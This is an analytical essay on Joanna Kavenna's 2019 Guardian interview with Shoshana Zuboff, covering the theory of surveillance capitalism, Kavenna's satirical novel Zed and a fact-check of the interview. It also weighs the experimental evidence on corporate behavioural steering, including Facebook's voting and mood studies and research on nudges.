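# Joanna Kavenna's 2019 Guardian interview with Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance capitalism

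## Zuboff's theory and Kavenna's novel before the interview

On 4 October 2019 the Guardian published the British novelist Joanna Kavenna's interview with Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published that January, Zuboff had argued that technology companies profit by predicting what people will do and then steering them towards it. Kavenna's novel *Zed*, a satire about a company that claims to predict everyone, had come out three months before the interview. The interview is worth studying because it contains several testable claims in a short space, and because Kavenna had already imagined how such a company might fail.

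### The theory in January 2019

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economic order that takes private human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Zuboff insists that it is a way of making money, not a technology. She writes in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that it is easy to imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but impossible to imagine surveillance capitalism without digital technology. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff objected that Schmidt had presented a business decision as a property of the technology.

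The theory runs in six steps:

1. A service records what its users do.
2. The company uses some of those records to improve the service, so that users get back the value of the data they gave off.
3. The rest is behavioural surplus: data about users beyond what the company needs to run or improve the service they are using.
4. Machine learning turns the surplus into prediction products, which are computed estimates of what a person will do.
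5. Businesses that profit from knowing this buy the estimates. Zuboff calls the trade a behavioural futures market, though nobody in it is betting on elections or the weather.
6. Sellers compete on accuracy, and the surest way to get a prediction right is to make it come true. So companies move from observing people to behavioural modification: influencing them so that they do what the company predicted or what a paying customer wants.

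Users supply the raw material in this scheme, and the product is the forecast made from it. They are therefore neither the customers nor quite the product, despite the old saying about free services. In *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, an early 2019 interview with The Intercept, Zuboff described calling data scientists to ask how anyone could publicly claim, as Schmidt had boasted in 2012, that Google does not sell its users' data. Zuboff concluded that a company has no reason to part with its raw material when it can sell what it computes from it. By the same reasoning, users who request their data under European privacy law get back what they put in, but not what the company computed from it.

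Zuboff's argument depends most on step 6, which she reaches gradually. Companies first need more data to make better predictions (economies of scale). Eventually, more of the same data no longer gives a company an edge, so it looks for variety (economies of scope). Collection spreads from the browser to cars, kitchens and streets, and it also goes deeper, into voice, gait, facial expression and mood. Finally, the company intervenes (economies of action). It times a "buy" button for the endorphin rise at the end of a run, or shuts down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, Zuboff says data scientists describe this change as a move from "monitoring" to "actuation".

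Much of the evidence for this last stage is testimony. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that the technology can make people do things, and that even five per cent of customers would count, though that figure was hypothetical. A software engineer described the goal as changing "people's actual behavior at scale". A research director at Gartner, a business advisory firm, wrote of companies moving from guaranteed performance to "guaranteed outcomes", and Zuboff reasons, fairly, that nobody can guarantee an outcome without the power to bring it about. But people describing their own systems have reason to overstate how well they work, and none of these remarks includes a measured effect.

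If companies turn out to steer people only weakly, less of Zuboff's theory fails than one might expect. The interviewer for The Intercept had looked up the interests that Facebook and Twitter had inferred and found them badly wrong. Zuboff replied that some predictions are clumsy and others uncannily precise, that outsiders can't see enough to judge, and that accuracy is almost secondary because the companies had no right to the raw material. The theory therefore contains two independent arguments. The first is about legitimacy, because companies take people's experience without asking. The second is about power, and it depends on the companies being able to steer people.

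Zuboff discusses legitimacy in terms of "decision rights" more than privacy. She argues that the right to decide what stays private has passed from many people to a few companies, not that privacy has vanished. In her view, formal consent does not solve this, and she uses the Nest thermostat as an example. Two University of London scholars calculated that someone who bought a single Nest thermostat and used its connected devices and apps would have to review nearly a thousand contracts. A buyer who refuses Nest's terms loses the updates that keep the device reliable and secure.

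### One search advertisement, from log to sale

Zuboff built the theory on Google's search advertising, so it makes the natural test case.

The first two steps are historical. Google collected data on searches as a by-product and at first treated the logs as waste. Its engineers then learned to use them to improve results. In 2001, investors were pressing for revenue because of the dot-com crash. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements ran beside, but Google now used its behavioural data to match advertisements to searches. Zuboff grants that many of these facts are well known but says that theorists had missed their significance. Calling the data a *surplus*, however, is an interpretation. It assumes a clear line between using the data to improve the service and using it for something else, and Google could answer that a more relevant advertisement is an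 improvement.

At step 4 the prediction is the chance that a particular user will click on a particular advertisement. This prediction is worth money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one advertiser offers £1 per click and 2 in 100 people who see the advertisement will click on it, so each showing earns 2p on average. A second advertiser offers only 60p per click, but 5 in 100 will click, so each showing earns 3p. A company that can estimate the click rates will pick the second advertiser and earn 50% more than a company that looks only at the bids and picks the first.

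Step 5 depends most on Zuboff's interpretation. The advertiser pays for a click or a place on a page and does not receive the forecasts themselves. Zuboff treats this as a sale of predictions because the estimate of what the user will do gives the place its value. Schmidt instead said Google had discovered that it was in "the auction business". Zuboff prefers an answer that Google's co-founder Larry Page gave in 2001, as the former executive Douglas Edwards recalled it, that if Google had a category it would be "personal information". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, a rise that became public only when the company listed its shares. Zuboff infers that behavioural surplus caused this growth, but Schmidt's remark suggests that the auctions were at least part of the cause.

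Advertising is a limited example, because every advertisement tries to influence somebody, and Zuboff concedes that advertisers always have. On this account, what is new is monitoring and shaping that run automatically, all the time, and far outside advertising. Car insurance is a better example, which Zuboff discusses in *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, a March 2016 essay for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. The passage on insurers, which Kritika printed in Slovak, describes telematics, the sensors that report on a car and its driver. Insurers turn data on where and how people drive into revenue, and the industry's own literature discusses using the data to influence drivers in real time. An insurer able to do that need not wait to see whether its estimate of a driver was right. The trade literature documents this ambition among insurers, while Zuboff's thesis is that competition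 is pushing the rest of the economy the same way.

Some of the cases support less of the chain than they seem to. In Laidler's *High tech is watching you* (2019), an interview for the Harvard Gazette, Zuboff cites a ProPublica report that breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea were secretly sending usage data to health insurers, which could use the data to justify paying less. This is an ugly example of surveillance with a commercial motive, but it shows only data reaching an insurer, not anyone selling a prediction or steering a patient.

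### Who coined the term

Laidler credits Zuboff with coining "surveillance capitalism" in 2014, but the phrase was in print slightly before the earliest use on Zuboff's own list of *Recent Articles*, a newspaper piece of 15 September 2014. Foster and McChesney's *Surveillance Capitalism* (2014) appeared in the July–August issue of the socialist magazine Monthly Review. Zuboff's academic statement of the theory, *Big Other* (2015), followed in April 2015. It compares Google's place in surveillance capitalism to General Motors' place in the managerial capitalism of the last century.

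The magazine's editors objected in Monthly Review's *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* (2018) that Zuboff had taken up the term in 2015 "without attribution". By Zuboff's list, the year is wrong, but Foster and McChesney did use the term first, by a few weeks. That gap can't show whether Zuboff borrowed the phrase or arrived at it independently. Foster and McChesney had written about an alliance of the military, advertisers and finance going back to the 1950s, whereas Zuboff writes about what companies do with individual behaviour.

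### Instrumentarian power

Companies that can steer people at scale hold a kind of power, and Zuboff thought the existing terms for it were misleading. Critics had been calling it "digital totalitarianism" and invoking Orwell. Zuboff proposed the term "instrumentarian power" for power that steers behaviour through digital devices, without terror or ideology.

The contrast with totalitarianism turns on what the ruler needs from the ruled. A totalitarian state wanted people's souls. It used violence and doctrine to remake them from the inside, and outward obedience was not enough. A company with instrumentarian power can leave belief alone. It needs people to act in ways that its machines can record and its customers will pay for, and it can be wholly indifferent to why they do so. Zuboff traces this indifference to radical behaviourism, the school of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which studied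 observable behaviour and set inner experience aside. In place of Big Brother Zuboff puts "Big Other", the network of sensors and software through which the steering happens. Nor is conformity the aim, as it was in earlier uses of behaviourist methods. A customer may be as eccentric as they like provided they turn up at the restaurant that paid for them to turn up. (Zuboff's example is the phone game *Pokémon Go*, whose players the game led to businesses that had paid for visitors.)

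People watching for secret police will miss surveillance capitalism. They lose what Zuboff calls the "right to the future tense", the ability to decide on a future and act to bring it about. She considers that ability the substance of free will, and thinks a democracy can't work without citizens who have it.

### *Zed*

Faber published Kavenna's novel *Zed* on 4 July 2019, according to The Portobello Bookshop. It is set in a near-future London where one company, Beetle, runs the transport and the currency and holds the state's security contracts. People wear a wristband called a BeetleBand, which reads their pulse and tells them to relax. Most have a Veep, or Very Intelligent Personal Assistant, with a name out of Dickens, and fridges comment on what people eat for breakfast. Beetle says wearing the band is a personal choice, but nobody can get insurance or a job without one.

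The readings feed the lifechain, an algorithm that continually recalculates what a person will do next from what they have done before. When George Mann, a partner in an engineering firm, leaves the office at 18:08, which is early for him, the system immediately revises his projected retirement age, health insurance payments and bonus prospects. Police arrest people based on its forecasts, called probability chains, and courts treat these as authoritative. Eloise Jayne, a security officer whose job includes such arrests, has refused to have a Veep. A Beetle manager tells her that an anomaly like this also makes the predictions less stable for everyone else.

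That night Mann murders his wife and two sons, which no forecast had suggested he would do. In *Zed*, Eloise then compares the system's predictions with Mann's behaviour. While he sleeps on a bench on the Isle of Sheppey, the probability chain for the next hour predicts that he will wake within ten minutes, walk 125 metres to a garage for food, wash his face and probably check into a Travelodge. Eloise asks for a version "inserting guilt", which predicts much the same itinerary but adds weeping. Instead, Mann sleeps for another 25 minutes, passes the garage, swims in the sea, walks past the hotel and orders a full English breakfast. The system was right that he would head east. Eloise now asks for a chain that assumes no guilt, and it predicts that Mann will finish his breakfast and commit another serious crime. Although she has just watched the system fail, she acts on this forecast and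 requests an Anti-Terror Droid, a robot that shoots at its own discretion.

According to Commonweal's review of *Zed*, Mann has hidden his BeetleBand in a vase of flowers on a café table, and the droid kills the man sitting there instead. Kirkus Reviews describes the victim, Lionel Bigman, as a bus driver and army veteran. Beetle's chief executive, Guy Matthias, blames human error, and the official story becomes "suicide by droid". The other explanations, according to Kavenna's own page for the book, are that the lifechain doesn't work or that somebody has hacked it, and both are worse for the company.

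Beetle's engineers call such events Zed, "a category definition that encapsulates disruptive elements of uncertainty". The label is a satire on statistical language. It turns an event that the algorithm failed to predict into a type of event, and so shifts the fault from the forecast to the person. Matthias also blames people when he says that humans are "complex in the wrong way", a line quoted in *Joanna Kavenna* by the critic Fran Bigman (who seems to share the victim's surname by chance). But the Zeds multiply. Publishers Weekly's *Zed* (2019) describes how the droid's mistake triggers a cascade of further errors, and soon Beetle's own employees are surprising themselves.

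The company tries two remedies other than improving its algorithm. One, BeetleInspire, rigs the information people receive so that they will make the decisions Beetle wants, while assuring them that the information is true. The Spectator Australia's *The novel Silicon Valley's tech moguls won't be amused to read* (2019) mentions that BeetleInspire is used to nudge a judge to rule in the company's favour. Matthias also uses it to try to make his estranged wife leave her new partner and come back to him, but she doesn't.

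Bespoke is a reduced language that limits what people can say by replacing offensive or alarming phrases with bland ones. In Commonweal's examples, an insult to a rich man becomes "person with money", and talk of suicide becomes a mild statement about feeling sad. Beetle presents Bespoke as a way to spare people offence. It would also suit a forecaster, since people with fewer things to say are easier to predict, and a despairing man who can only report sadness no longer looks like an exception. In practice it produces babble. In a conversation that Fran Bigman reproduces, a Veep speaking Bespoke tries to pass on Matthias's wishes to an employee, who can't work out what to do. The Zeds affect this remedy too. According to Marco News' *Technology takes over in Joanna Kavenna's distressingly dystopian, relevant 'Zed'* (2020), the glitches that make the Veeps malfunction also confuse the language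 program.

Kavenna was talking about *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* by the summer of 2019, when Fran Bigman spent a day walking with her. Her novel came out less than six months after Zuboff's book, so Zuboff's ideas had little time to influence it unless Kavenna had read her earlier essays.

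## The interview of September and October 2019

Kavenna met Zuboff at HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of philosophy and music on Hampstead Heath in London, on the weekend of 21 and 22 September 2019. She watched Zuboff speak in a tent, then talked with her beside some parked vans. In January, Naughton (2019) had asked Zuboff ten questions for *'The goal is to automate us'* in the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. Kavenna instead wrote a profile that combines the talk, the conversation and her own account of Zuboff's life.

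The form makes it harder to tell when Zuboff is answering a question. Her joke about a hidden microphone comes from the talk. The phrase "a coup from above" comes from the definition that opens her book, which David Patrikarakos describes in the Literary Review as eight declarative statements. Other remarks answer Kavenna directly, and Kavenna supplies many of the links between remarks. Interviewers seem to have trouble getting short answers from Zuboff. The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023) describes her answering questions with step-by-step explanations from first principles.

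Kavenna recounts that seeing some hulking David Smith sculptures in Washington's National Gallery of Art in 1978 convinced Zuboff that computerisation would be the next industrial revolution. Zuboff began a notebook, which survived when lightning burned down her house in 2009. Kavenna calls such moments "crux points" and presents the fight over surveillance capitalism as the next one. The profile is sympathetic throughout. It opens with Naomi Klein's praise of the book as digital self-defence and a comparison with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, both of which also appear in *Praise for The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* on Zuboff's website. Kavenna quotes no critic of the book, but she puts the other side's case in several of her questions.

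### Selling certainty

Zuboff first says that surveillance capitalists "sell certainty" to business customers that want to know whether to give someone a mortgage, what to charge them and whether they drive safely. She then restates the last step of her theory, that companies make their predictions come true.

"Certainty" is too strong a word for what these companies sell, since even a small chance of a click is worth money.

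A bigger difficulty is that the businesses in Zuboff's examples have different incentives. An advertiser who pays for clicks wants the predicted click to happen. A bank that predicts a borrower will default doesn't want the default, and will refuse the loan or charge more for it. An insurer that expects a driver to crash would much prefer that the driver didn't. Making a prediction come true and making a customer money are therefore separate aims, which coincide in advertising but not in lending or insurance. Zuboff's claim about steering still holds if it means that companies steer people toward whatever makes their customers money. But then a company might steer people to make its own forecast false, as an insurer does when it gets a bad driver to slow down, and that is harder to call an assault on anyone's autonomy.

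### A promise to oneself

The assault on autonomy is the centre of the interview. Zuboff tells Kavenna that philosophers describe free will as closing a gap between the present and the future. People promise themselves that they will go to a meeting or make a phone call, and the promise loses its meaning if companies treat them as a mass of users "to be herded and coaxed". In her book she takes the gap from the philosopher John Searle, who located it between a person's reasons for acting and the act itself. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

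1. People exercise free will when they promise themselves to do something later and then do it.
2. Such a promise means something only if it affects what they later do.
3. Companies steer people, so that what they later do depends on what somebody has paid for and not on what they promised.
4. Therefore the promises become meaningless, and people lose their free will.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose a woman promises herself on Monday that she will phone her brother at six on Tuesday. A friend mentions that he works until eight, so she puts the call off. The friend influenced her by giving her a reason, and she revised the promise herself. Now suppose an app has learned that she is most likely to pick up her phone just before six. It sends her a video, then another, and she looks up at seven, annoyed. Nobody gave her a reason to break her promise, and she would probably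 have resisted if she had known what the app was doing.

This suggests two tests for when influence defeats a promise: whether it works through the person's own judgement, and whether it would still work if she understood it. Plenty of ordinary selling fails both, such as putting sweets by the supermarket till to encourage impulse buying, so the app differs from the supermarket partly in degree. The supermarket arranges its sweets once for everybody, while the app shows one woman a video at a moment chosen for her, records what worked and tries something else the next day, and she sees only the video.

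Even so, the argument proves less than Zuboff wants. Much commercial steering happens when people have no plan. Someone who is hungry and has nowhere in mind breaks no promise by walking into the restaurant that paid for the visit. Some steering helps people keep their promises, as a reminder at six o'clock would. Steering also usually changes only the odds that people keep a promise. If 60 people in 100 would have kept a resolution and an app cuts that to 55, the app has done harm, but it has not made the promises of those 55 meaningless.

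A weaker version holds up better, in which the app could have distracted the woman but didn't because nobody had paid for that hour. She kept her promise, but only because the company had no interest in her breaking it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination, and counts it as a loss of freedom even when the stronger party leaves the weaker one alone. Zuboff doesn't put it this way to Kavenna, but the idea fits her picture of companies indifferent to what people believe or want. It still requires that companies be able to steer people when they choose to.

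### Faces, founders and secrets

Zuboff's complaint about faces doesn't need that assumption. Companies "have no right to my face", she says, and she should decide whether her face, home, car or voice becomes data. Companies would find it harder to justify collecting faces in the street than search queries, because a passer-by has signed up for nothing and isn't using any service that the data could improve. The example was topical, since the Financial Times had reported in August 2019 that the developer of the King's Cross estate, a few miles from the festival, was using facial recognition on the public. That case supports Zuboff on consent but gives little support to her account of the economy, because a property developer watching its own land isn't obviously selling predictions.

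She also does not accept that people have agreed to something merely because they have got used to it. She tells Kavenna that getting farmers to work in factories was at first like trying to make a deer pull a plough. Eventually "the deer took the plough", and people forgot that factory work had ever seemed strange. She says she wrote the book in a hurry, before the same could happen with surveillance capitalism.

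Kavenna asks whether Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page and Sergey Brin were just happy utopians who opened Pandora's box by accident. Zuboff smiles and replies, "This was world-historical wealth creation." Her answer explains why the founders would carry on, but not what they intended at the start. Business Standard's *The art of tech poaching* gives a fuller answer on Zuboff's behalf, that whatever the founders believed about building community, economic survival came first, and their services flourished because they met real needs. On that reading, the founders' sincerity hardly matters. The reading also fits poorly with the conquest metaphor that Kavenna picks up from the book, in which private experience is the "last virgin territory", because conquerors seldom offer useful services to the people they conquer. One reviewer excerpted by Book Marks found the book's long comparison of tech executives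 with Spanish conquistadors "frankly ridiculous".

Next Kavenna raises Eric Schmidt's advice that people who want to keep something secret perhaps shouldn't be doing it. Zuboff replies that "if you have nothing to hide then you are nothing." This is false if taken literally, but her argument is historical. People became individuals, with inner lives of their own to keep or share, over the same centuries in which they won political freedom, and she thinks the two depend on each other. She adds that she isn't defending the libertarian individualism associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Schmidt's remark can also be refuted without a theory of history, because people hide things that aren't shameful, such as an illness or a job application.

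Zuboff repeats that surveillance capitalism is not Big Brother, since nobody is coming to take people to the Gulag. She makes a partial exception for China, where she sees an attempt to attach the same technologies to a repressive state. The Wall Street Journal's *The New Big Brother* (2019) nevertheless used the older image in its headline. The New Statesman's reviewer kept closer to the prospect Zuboff envisions, in which people surrender their humanity without noticing and no police are needed.

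### The quarrel with Sunstein and Thaler

Kavenna then puts the case for nudging, which means presenting options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one without forbidding the others. In *Nudge* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued that governments and employers could nudge people for their own good. Zuboff disagrees vigorously. She calls a nudge "an act of power over the other" and says one could educate or alert people instead. She adds that Thaler's respectability made the surveillance capitalists bolder.

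Sunstein and Thaler had answered much of this in advance. They argued that somebody has to arrange the options. A cafeteria, for example, must put some food first, and that food will sell better. Since no arrangement is neutral, it may as well help people get what they themselves would judge to be better for them. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In a 2015 column for the New York Times, Thaler added that nudges should be transparent and never misleading, and that opting out should take one click if possible. Hardly any of the practices Zuboff describes would meet these conditions. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and calorie labels as nudges, and these do educate or alert people.

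So Zuboff's blanket objection fails, but part of it is right. Automatic enrolment in a pension works largely because people don't stop to think about it, and the scheme's designer decides what savers would want on reflection. The cafeteria argument is also weaker for software. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, but it doesn't have to study each customer and rearrange the counter as they walk in. Thaler's rules are voluntary, and outsiders can't check whether a company follows them if it hides how it steers people.

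The historical charge is weaker, because by Zuboff's own account Google began exploiting behavioural surplus in 2001, seven years before *Nudge* was published. Thaler may have made later practices somewhat more respectable, but Zuboff gives Kavenna no example of a company that relied on him.

### Cambridge Analytica and a ban

Zuboff says that Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, showed that the firm was "simply mimicking a day in the life of a surveillance capitalist". Kavenna draws the inference, asking whether voting has replaced buying. Zuboff answers more broadly that democracy is "on the ropes" in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, in no small measure because of surveillance capitalism. Her theory predicts that the methods would transfer to politics, since it treats the customer's purpose as irrelevant. But a firm can copy a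 method without getting the same results, and she offers Kavenna no evidence that Cambridge Analytica changed any votes.

Kavenna says that people object and nothing happens, and asks whether this leads to lassitude. Zuboff answers that regulation should outlaw markets that trade in human futures, as countries once outlawed the slave trade. Programs could then run as a "closed loop", in which data goes back only to the people it came from. The model in Zuboff's book is the Aware Home, a Georgia Tech project from 2000 whose designers intended the occupants to control the data the house collected about them.

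The comparison with slavery is inflammatory but useful. Abolitionists held that some things must not be sold at any price, so they didn't need to show that the slave trade was inefficient. Zuboff's ban likewise wouldn't require proof that companies steer people well, but it would need a definition of what is banned, which is hard to write. Google's advertisers buy clicks and places on a page, so a law against selling predictions might miss the business that her theory describes. A broader law might cover credit scores and ordinary insurance, which have always depended on guessing what people will do. Zuboff doesn't tell Kavenna where she would draw the line.

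### Checking the public record

The interview also contains several factual claims, and most of them are sound in outline.

The microphone was in Nest Secure, a home alarm that Google had sold since 2017 without listing the microphone in its specifications. Buyers found out in February 2019, when Google announced that the alarm would work with its voice assistant. Google called the omission an error and said the microphone had been off by default. Zuboff plainly doesn't believe it was an error, but the record doesn't show whether it was.

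Kavenna writes that Google launched Gmail in 2004 and "subsequently admitted" scanning private correspondence, but Google said at the launch that its computers would scan messages to choose advertisements. Privacy groups protested within days. In 2017 Google announced that it would stop scanning messages for that purpose.

According to Zuboff, Page asked how Google could follow any law from before the internet. At a Google conference in May 2013, Page complained that the laws in force when the company listed its shares were 50 years old, and said that a law that old couldn't be right. He was calling the rules on share listings out of date, but Zuboff turns this into a claim that Google was exempt from old laws in general.

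Kavenna puts "privacy is no longer a social norm" in quotation marks, but the words appear to be a paraphrase. Zuckerberg said in January 2010 that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that the social norm had "evolved over time". The wording probably comes from the Guardian's headline on the story, "Privacy no longer a social norm, says Facebook founder". Kavenna reports Schmidt's advice accurately. He gave it in 2009, in the same answer in which he said that search engines retain data.

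Kavenna's figures for the share of the world's information in digital form, 1% in 1986 and 98% in 2013, come from two sources. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *Science* in 2011 that the share rose from about 1% in 1986 to 94% in 2007. The 98% matches a 2013 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. Hilbert and López measured storage in bytes, so an hour of video counts as much as thousands of novels. The rise therefore mostly reflects a large increase in new digital material, and is a poor measure of how much of anyone's private life companies had captured.

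### The interview and *Zed*

Kavenna never mentions her own novel in the interview, so any comparison has to rest on what she said elsewhere. There is no good evidence that Zuboff influenced *Zed*. Zuboff's book was one of several topics that came up on Kavenna's walk with Bigman, along with bell-ringing, Camus and the anniversary of the moon landing. Prospect (2019) lists an article by Kavenna in its July issue about how "a new form of capitalism is taking aim at our private lives", but this shows only that she was writing on the subject when *Zed* came out, by which time the novel was finished.

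The most direct evidence is an exchange that Literary Hub published later that year, in which the poet Jana Prikryl asked Kavenna whether she had Orwell or any other models in mind. Kavenna named Orwell, the philologist Victor Klemperer's study of Nazi language and Owen Barfield's *Saving the Appearances*. She also mentioned Edward Snowden and Borges, but not Zuboff. Her interest in dystopias also predates Zuboff's term. One strand of *The Birth of Love* (2010) has a totalitarian government that bans natural birth. Granta (2020), in its own introduction to a podcast with Kavenna, described *Zed* as a book about the psychological cost of surveillance capitalism.

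The two writers do agree that technology companies steer people. Kavenna told Prikryl that a walker in a city chooses between forking paths, whereas technology companies nudge people down one of them, as if the streets kept rearranging themselves to lead to another enormous shop. She asked whether anyone can be free when reality changes around them to influence what they want. The two also agree that some choices are only apparent. In a passage that Prikryl quotes from *Zed*, people may refuse to let Bespoke, Beetle's simplified language, correct what they type, but they must refuse again for every word. Thaler's one-click rule would forbid this, and the passage fairly caricatures the contracts that Zuboff says come with a thermostat. Kavenna's question about the founders also has a counterpart in the novel. According to The Spectator, the novel's satire is aimed at technocrats who think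 they are idealists and so assume that all their ideas do good.

Kavenna and Zuboff disagree about whether people can be made predictable. Kavenna told Prikryl that the vision of a perfectible, mathematical human "doesn't really work", because people are too complex and unpredictable. Zuboff fears that companies can make them predictable. Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, warns that a deterministic view like Zuboff's may inadvertently support the hype about all-powerful algorithms, a criticism that applies less to *Zed*. But Kavenna's point doesn't defeat Zuboff's, because companies can change average behaviour even if individuals remain unpredictable. A shop that gets 12 of every 100 visitors to buy something, up from 10, has steered people profitably, even if it couldn't have predicted which two would change their minds.

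Kavenna also keeps the Orwellian elements that Zuboff sets aside. She told Prikryl that oppressive regimes with utopian aims always try to redefine language to control consciousness, and Beetle attempts this with Bespoke. The companies Zuboff describes do not need to control what people think or send anyone to arrest them, whereas in *Zed* the police act on Beetle's forecasts and its droids shoot people. Commonweal notes that Beetle shares world domination with a Chinese competitor, Mèng. The novel largely removes Zuboff's distinction between Western companies and a repressive state.

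The deepest difference is about what freedom means. The novelist Sam Byers, quoted in *Review Excerpts* on Joanna Kavenna's website, reads *Zed* as an argument for unpredictability "as its own kind of freedom". For Zuboff, freedom means making a promise about the future and keeping it, and people who reliably do that are easy to predict. George Mann is about as unpredictable as anyone in the novel, since no forecast included his murders, but it would be odd to call him its freest character.

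## Experiments that test the interview's claims, 2010 to 2026

Experiments can test two of the interview's claims, that companies can predict what individuals will do and that they can steer their behaviour. The only experimental evidence in the interview is about steering. Kavenna writes that Facebook conducted "massive-scale contagion experiments" in 2012 and 2013 to see if it could affect people's emotions and behaviour without their knowing. The phrase refers to two published studies, one about voting and one about mood.

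### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users in the United States a message encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message, and the message without faces made no difference to turnout.

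An effect of 0.39 points is about four extra voters for every thousand people who saw the faces. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The direct estimate is lower than 0.39% of 60 million, which is 234,000, because they counted only users they could match to voting records. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so it could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. Most of the estimated extra votes came through friends, who may have done some of the persuading face to face.

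An effect this small can still decide an election. If a company showed the message only to a million supporters of one candidate in a close state, and it worked equally well, the candidate would gain about 3,900 votes, roughly seven times George W. Bush's 537-vote margin in Florida in 2000. But the company wouldn't have controlled any particular voter. The other 996,100 would have done what they were going to do anyway, and the company couldn't tell which 3,900 it had influenced.

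The mood experiment was more secretive and had an even smaller effect. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group's News Feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. Comparison groups lost posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) compared the emotional words that the 689,003 participants used in their own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The average participant wrote under 200 words that week, so it would take more than five weeks of posting for the effect to add up to one fewer positive word. Word counts are only an indirect measure of how people felt.

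Kramer and colleagues answer that small effects add up, and that at Facebook's size in early 2013, the effect they found would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The voting study used the same arithmetic, but the harm or benefit is less clear here.

The interview's dates are only partly right, since 2012 is defensible but neither study ran or was published in 2013. The voting experiment ran in 2010 and was published in September 2012. The mood experiment ran in January 2012 and was published in June 2014. *Social influence and political mobilization*, by Jones, Bond and colleagues, reports that Facebook repeated the voting experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The conference abstract *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) gives the number of users in the repeat as 120 million.

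The charge of bypassing awareness fits the mood experiment much better than the voting experiment. Users in the voting experiment could see a message asking them to vote, even if they didn't know that researchers would check whether they had, while nobody in the mood experiment could see which posts were missing. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook was not obliged to follow the usual rules on research with human subjects, but may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out. That supports Zuboff's argument about legitimacy, whatever the size of the effect. The two experiments also support her fear that a platform has the power to shift a population, but not her picture of companies herding users.

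### Advertising, nudges and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook wasn't trying to sell anything in either experiment, so advertising experiments are a closer test of the business Zuboff describes. The best-known result in her favour is in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people, with wording that either matched or didn't match personality traits inferred from what users had liked. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But only 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people who saw an advertisement in the beauty-product experiment bought something. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) also objected that Facebook's own software had chosen which users saw each advertisement,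 so the groups may have differed from the start.

Zuboff built her theory on search advertising. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), reports a large test in which eBay stopped buying search advertisements in some parts of the United States. Sales hardly changed, because regular customers found the site anyway. The advertisements had some effect on people who were new to eBay or seldom used it.

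The interview conflates predicting behavior with influencing it, and this result shows the difference. The person most likely to click on an eBay advertisement may already be on the way to eBay. A company that predicts clicks well will find such people and charge advertisers for reaching them, and its predictions will be correct even if it hasn't influenced anyone. Accurate prediction can therefore be profitable because buyers mistake it for influence, and the businesses in Zuboff's account may be buying less influence than they think.

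The average effect found in research on nudges can depend heavily on which studies are published. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for a cheap intervention. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that journals favour positive results. After correcting for this, they found an average of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. That average combines very different interventions, so it doesn't show that every nudge fails.

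*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) largely avoided publication bias by using the complete records of two American organisations that run nudges for governments. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. Even if a nudge is an act of power, as Zuboff holds, its effect is usually small. Technology companies' nudges might work better than governments' because the companies can test thousands of variations and see the results at once, but they seldom publish their trials.

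Cambridge Analytica advertised far larger effects. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in December 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users who took a personality quiz by falsely promising not to collect their names. The quiz also gathered data on tens of millions of their friends. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff doubted them. Neither inquiry measured the firm's effect on how people voted.

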